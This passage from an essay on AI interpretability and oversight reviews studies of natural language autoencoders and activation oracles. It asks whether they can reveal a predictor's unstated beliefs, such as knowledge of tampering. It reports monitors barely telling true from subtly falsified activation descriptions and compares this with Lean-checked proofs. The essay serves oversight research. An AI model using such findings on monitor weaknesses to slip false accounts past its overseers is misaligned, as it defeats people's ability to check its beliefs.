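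Bazzani and Mossing (2026) come closest to testing latent knowledge directly in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They chose facts that help a model predict text but that it is bad at reporting: a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for each fact in 32 different ways. With almost every wording, Qwen did better when it read an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than when it read the document. So the NLA recovered something that the model couldn't report when asked.

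However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either when given only the document. The owners of a small predictor could therefore ask a stronger AI instead. They need the NLA most when the predictor is their strongest model, but then they have no better model to check the answers.

Guessing is a bigger problem with behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for puzzling behaviour in ordinary conversations and found its causes by experiment. For example, the model Gemma gave the wrong output for a function called with the values 10 and 2, answering with the numbers from 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

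An AI judge, Opus 4.8, then predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could use an activation oracle, an NLA, or a sparse autoencoder with automatic labels, but none of them improved its predictions on the 1,294 test questions about Gemma. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night looking for better ways to use each tool and found none that helped. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated that the cause led to the behaviour for only 0.6% of the changes that affected the behaviour.

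They also reconsidered four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to explain strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The cause that the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. An auditor might therefore have thought of these explanations without the NLA, though this doesn't mean the NLA was guessing.

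These experiments tested causes that one can discover by editing a prompt, but the vault's owners want to know whether the predictor represents tampering. A tool might reveal that even if it can't explain what the tampering leads to. The most worrying result for them is in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). When a monitoring model compared an NLA's true account of an activation with accounts of other activations, it picked the true one all 320 times. When the alternatives were fluent accounts of the *same* activation with one, two or four false claims, it picked the true one only 56 to 64% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. "The camera shows a diamond and the room is secure" might therefore be hard to tell apart from "the camera shows a diamond and the room is empty".

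Oracles have similar problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their own oracles' scores by about 10%. They prefer NLAs partly because an oracle can use the question to guess the answer.

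Developers can train these tools to make fewer false claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final training stage in which an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but when they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check claims only against the text, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to claims about conclusions the model has not stated. ARC raised the same question about reporters trained on easy cases.

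*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes instead training the model under study alongside simple probes, so that chosen facts stay easy to read. This requires correct labels for those facts, so the owners could use it for ordinary camera faults but not for a kind of tampering they don't know exists.

### A proof that people can check before they understand it

In mathematics, an AI's work can be trustworthy even when nobody has followed it. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach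 until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

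Five days after the release, a 76,000-line version appeared, which would take about 21 hours to read at the same speed. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician not involved in the work, confirmed both versions with computer checks. In this case, explicit reasoning became more than 200 times shorter within a week. This is mildly encouraging for ARC's teaching proposal, because it suggests that the first explanation an AI finds may be far longer than necessary. Assistants can try any shortcut, since Lean will reject the ones that don't work.

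No comparable check exists for a belief that a model hasn't stated. Lean needs a precise statement of what is to be proved, and mathematicians can confirm that the statement of the Riemann hypothesis means what Riemann meant. To check "the predictor believes that the camera feed is false" in this way, someone would first have to define that belief in terms of the predictor's activations, and finding the right definition is the problem the owners wanted the assistants to solve. Lean also certifies only that the theorem is true. It doesn't show what Claude believed while looking for the proof, or whether the published steps are the ones that led Claude to it.

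The reconstruction is the closest thing an NLA has to a proof checker like Lean. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut explanations down to two or three sentences, the reconstructions became much worse, which confirms that the shorter explanations had lost information. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.
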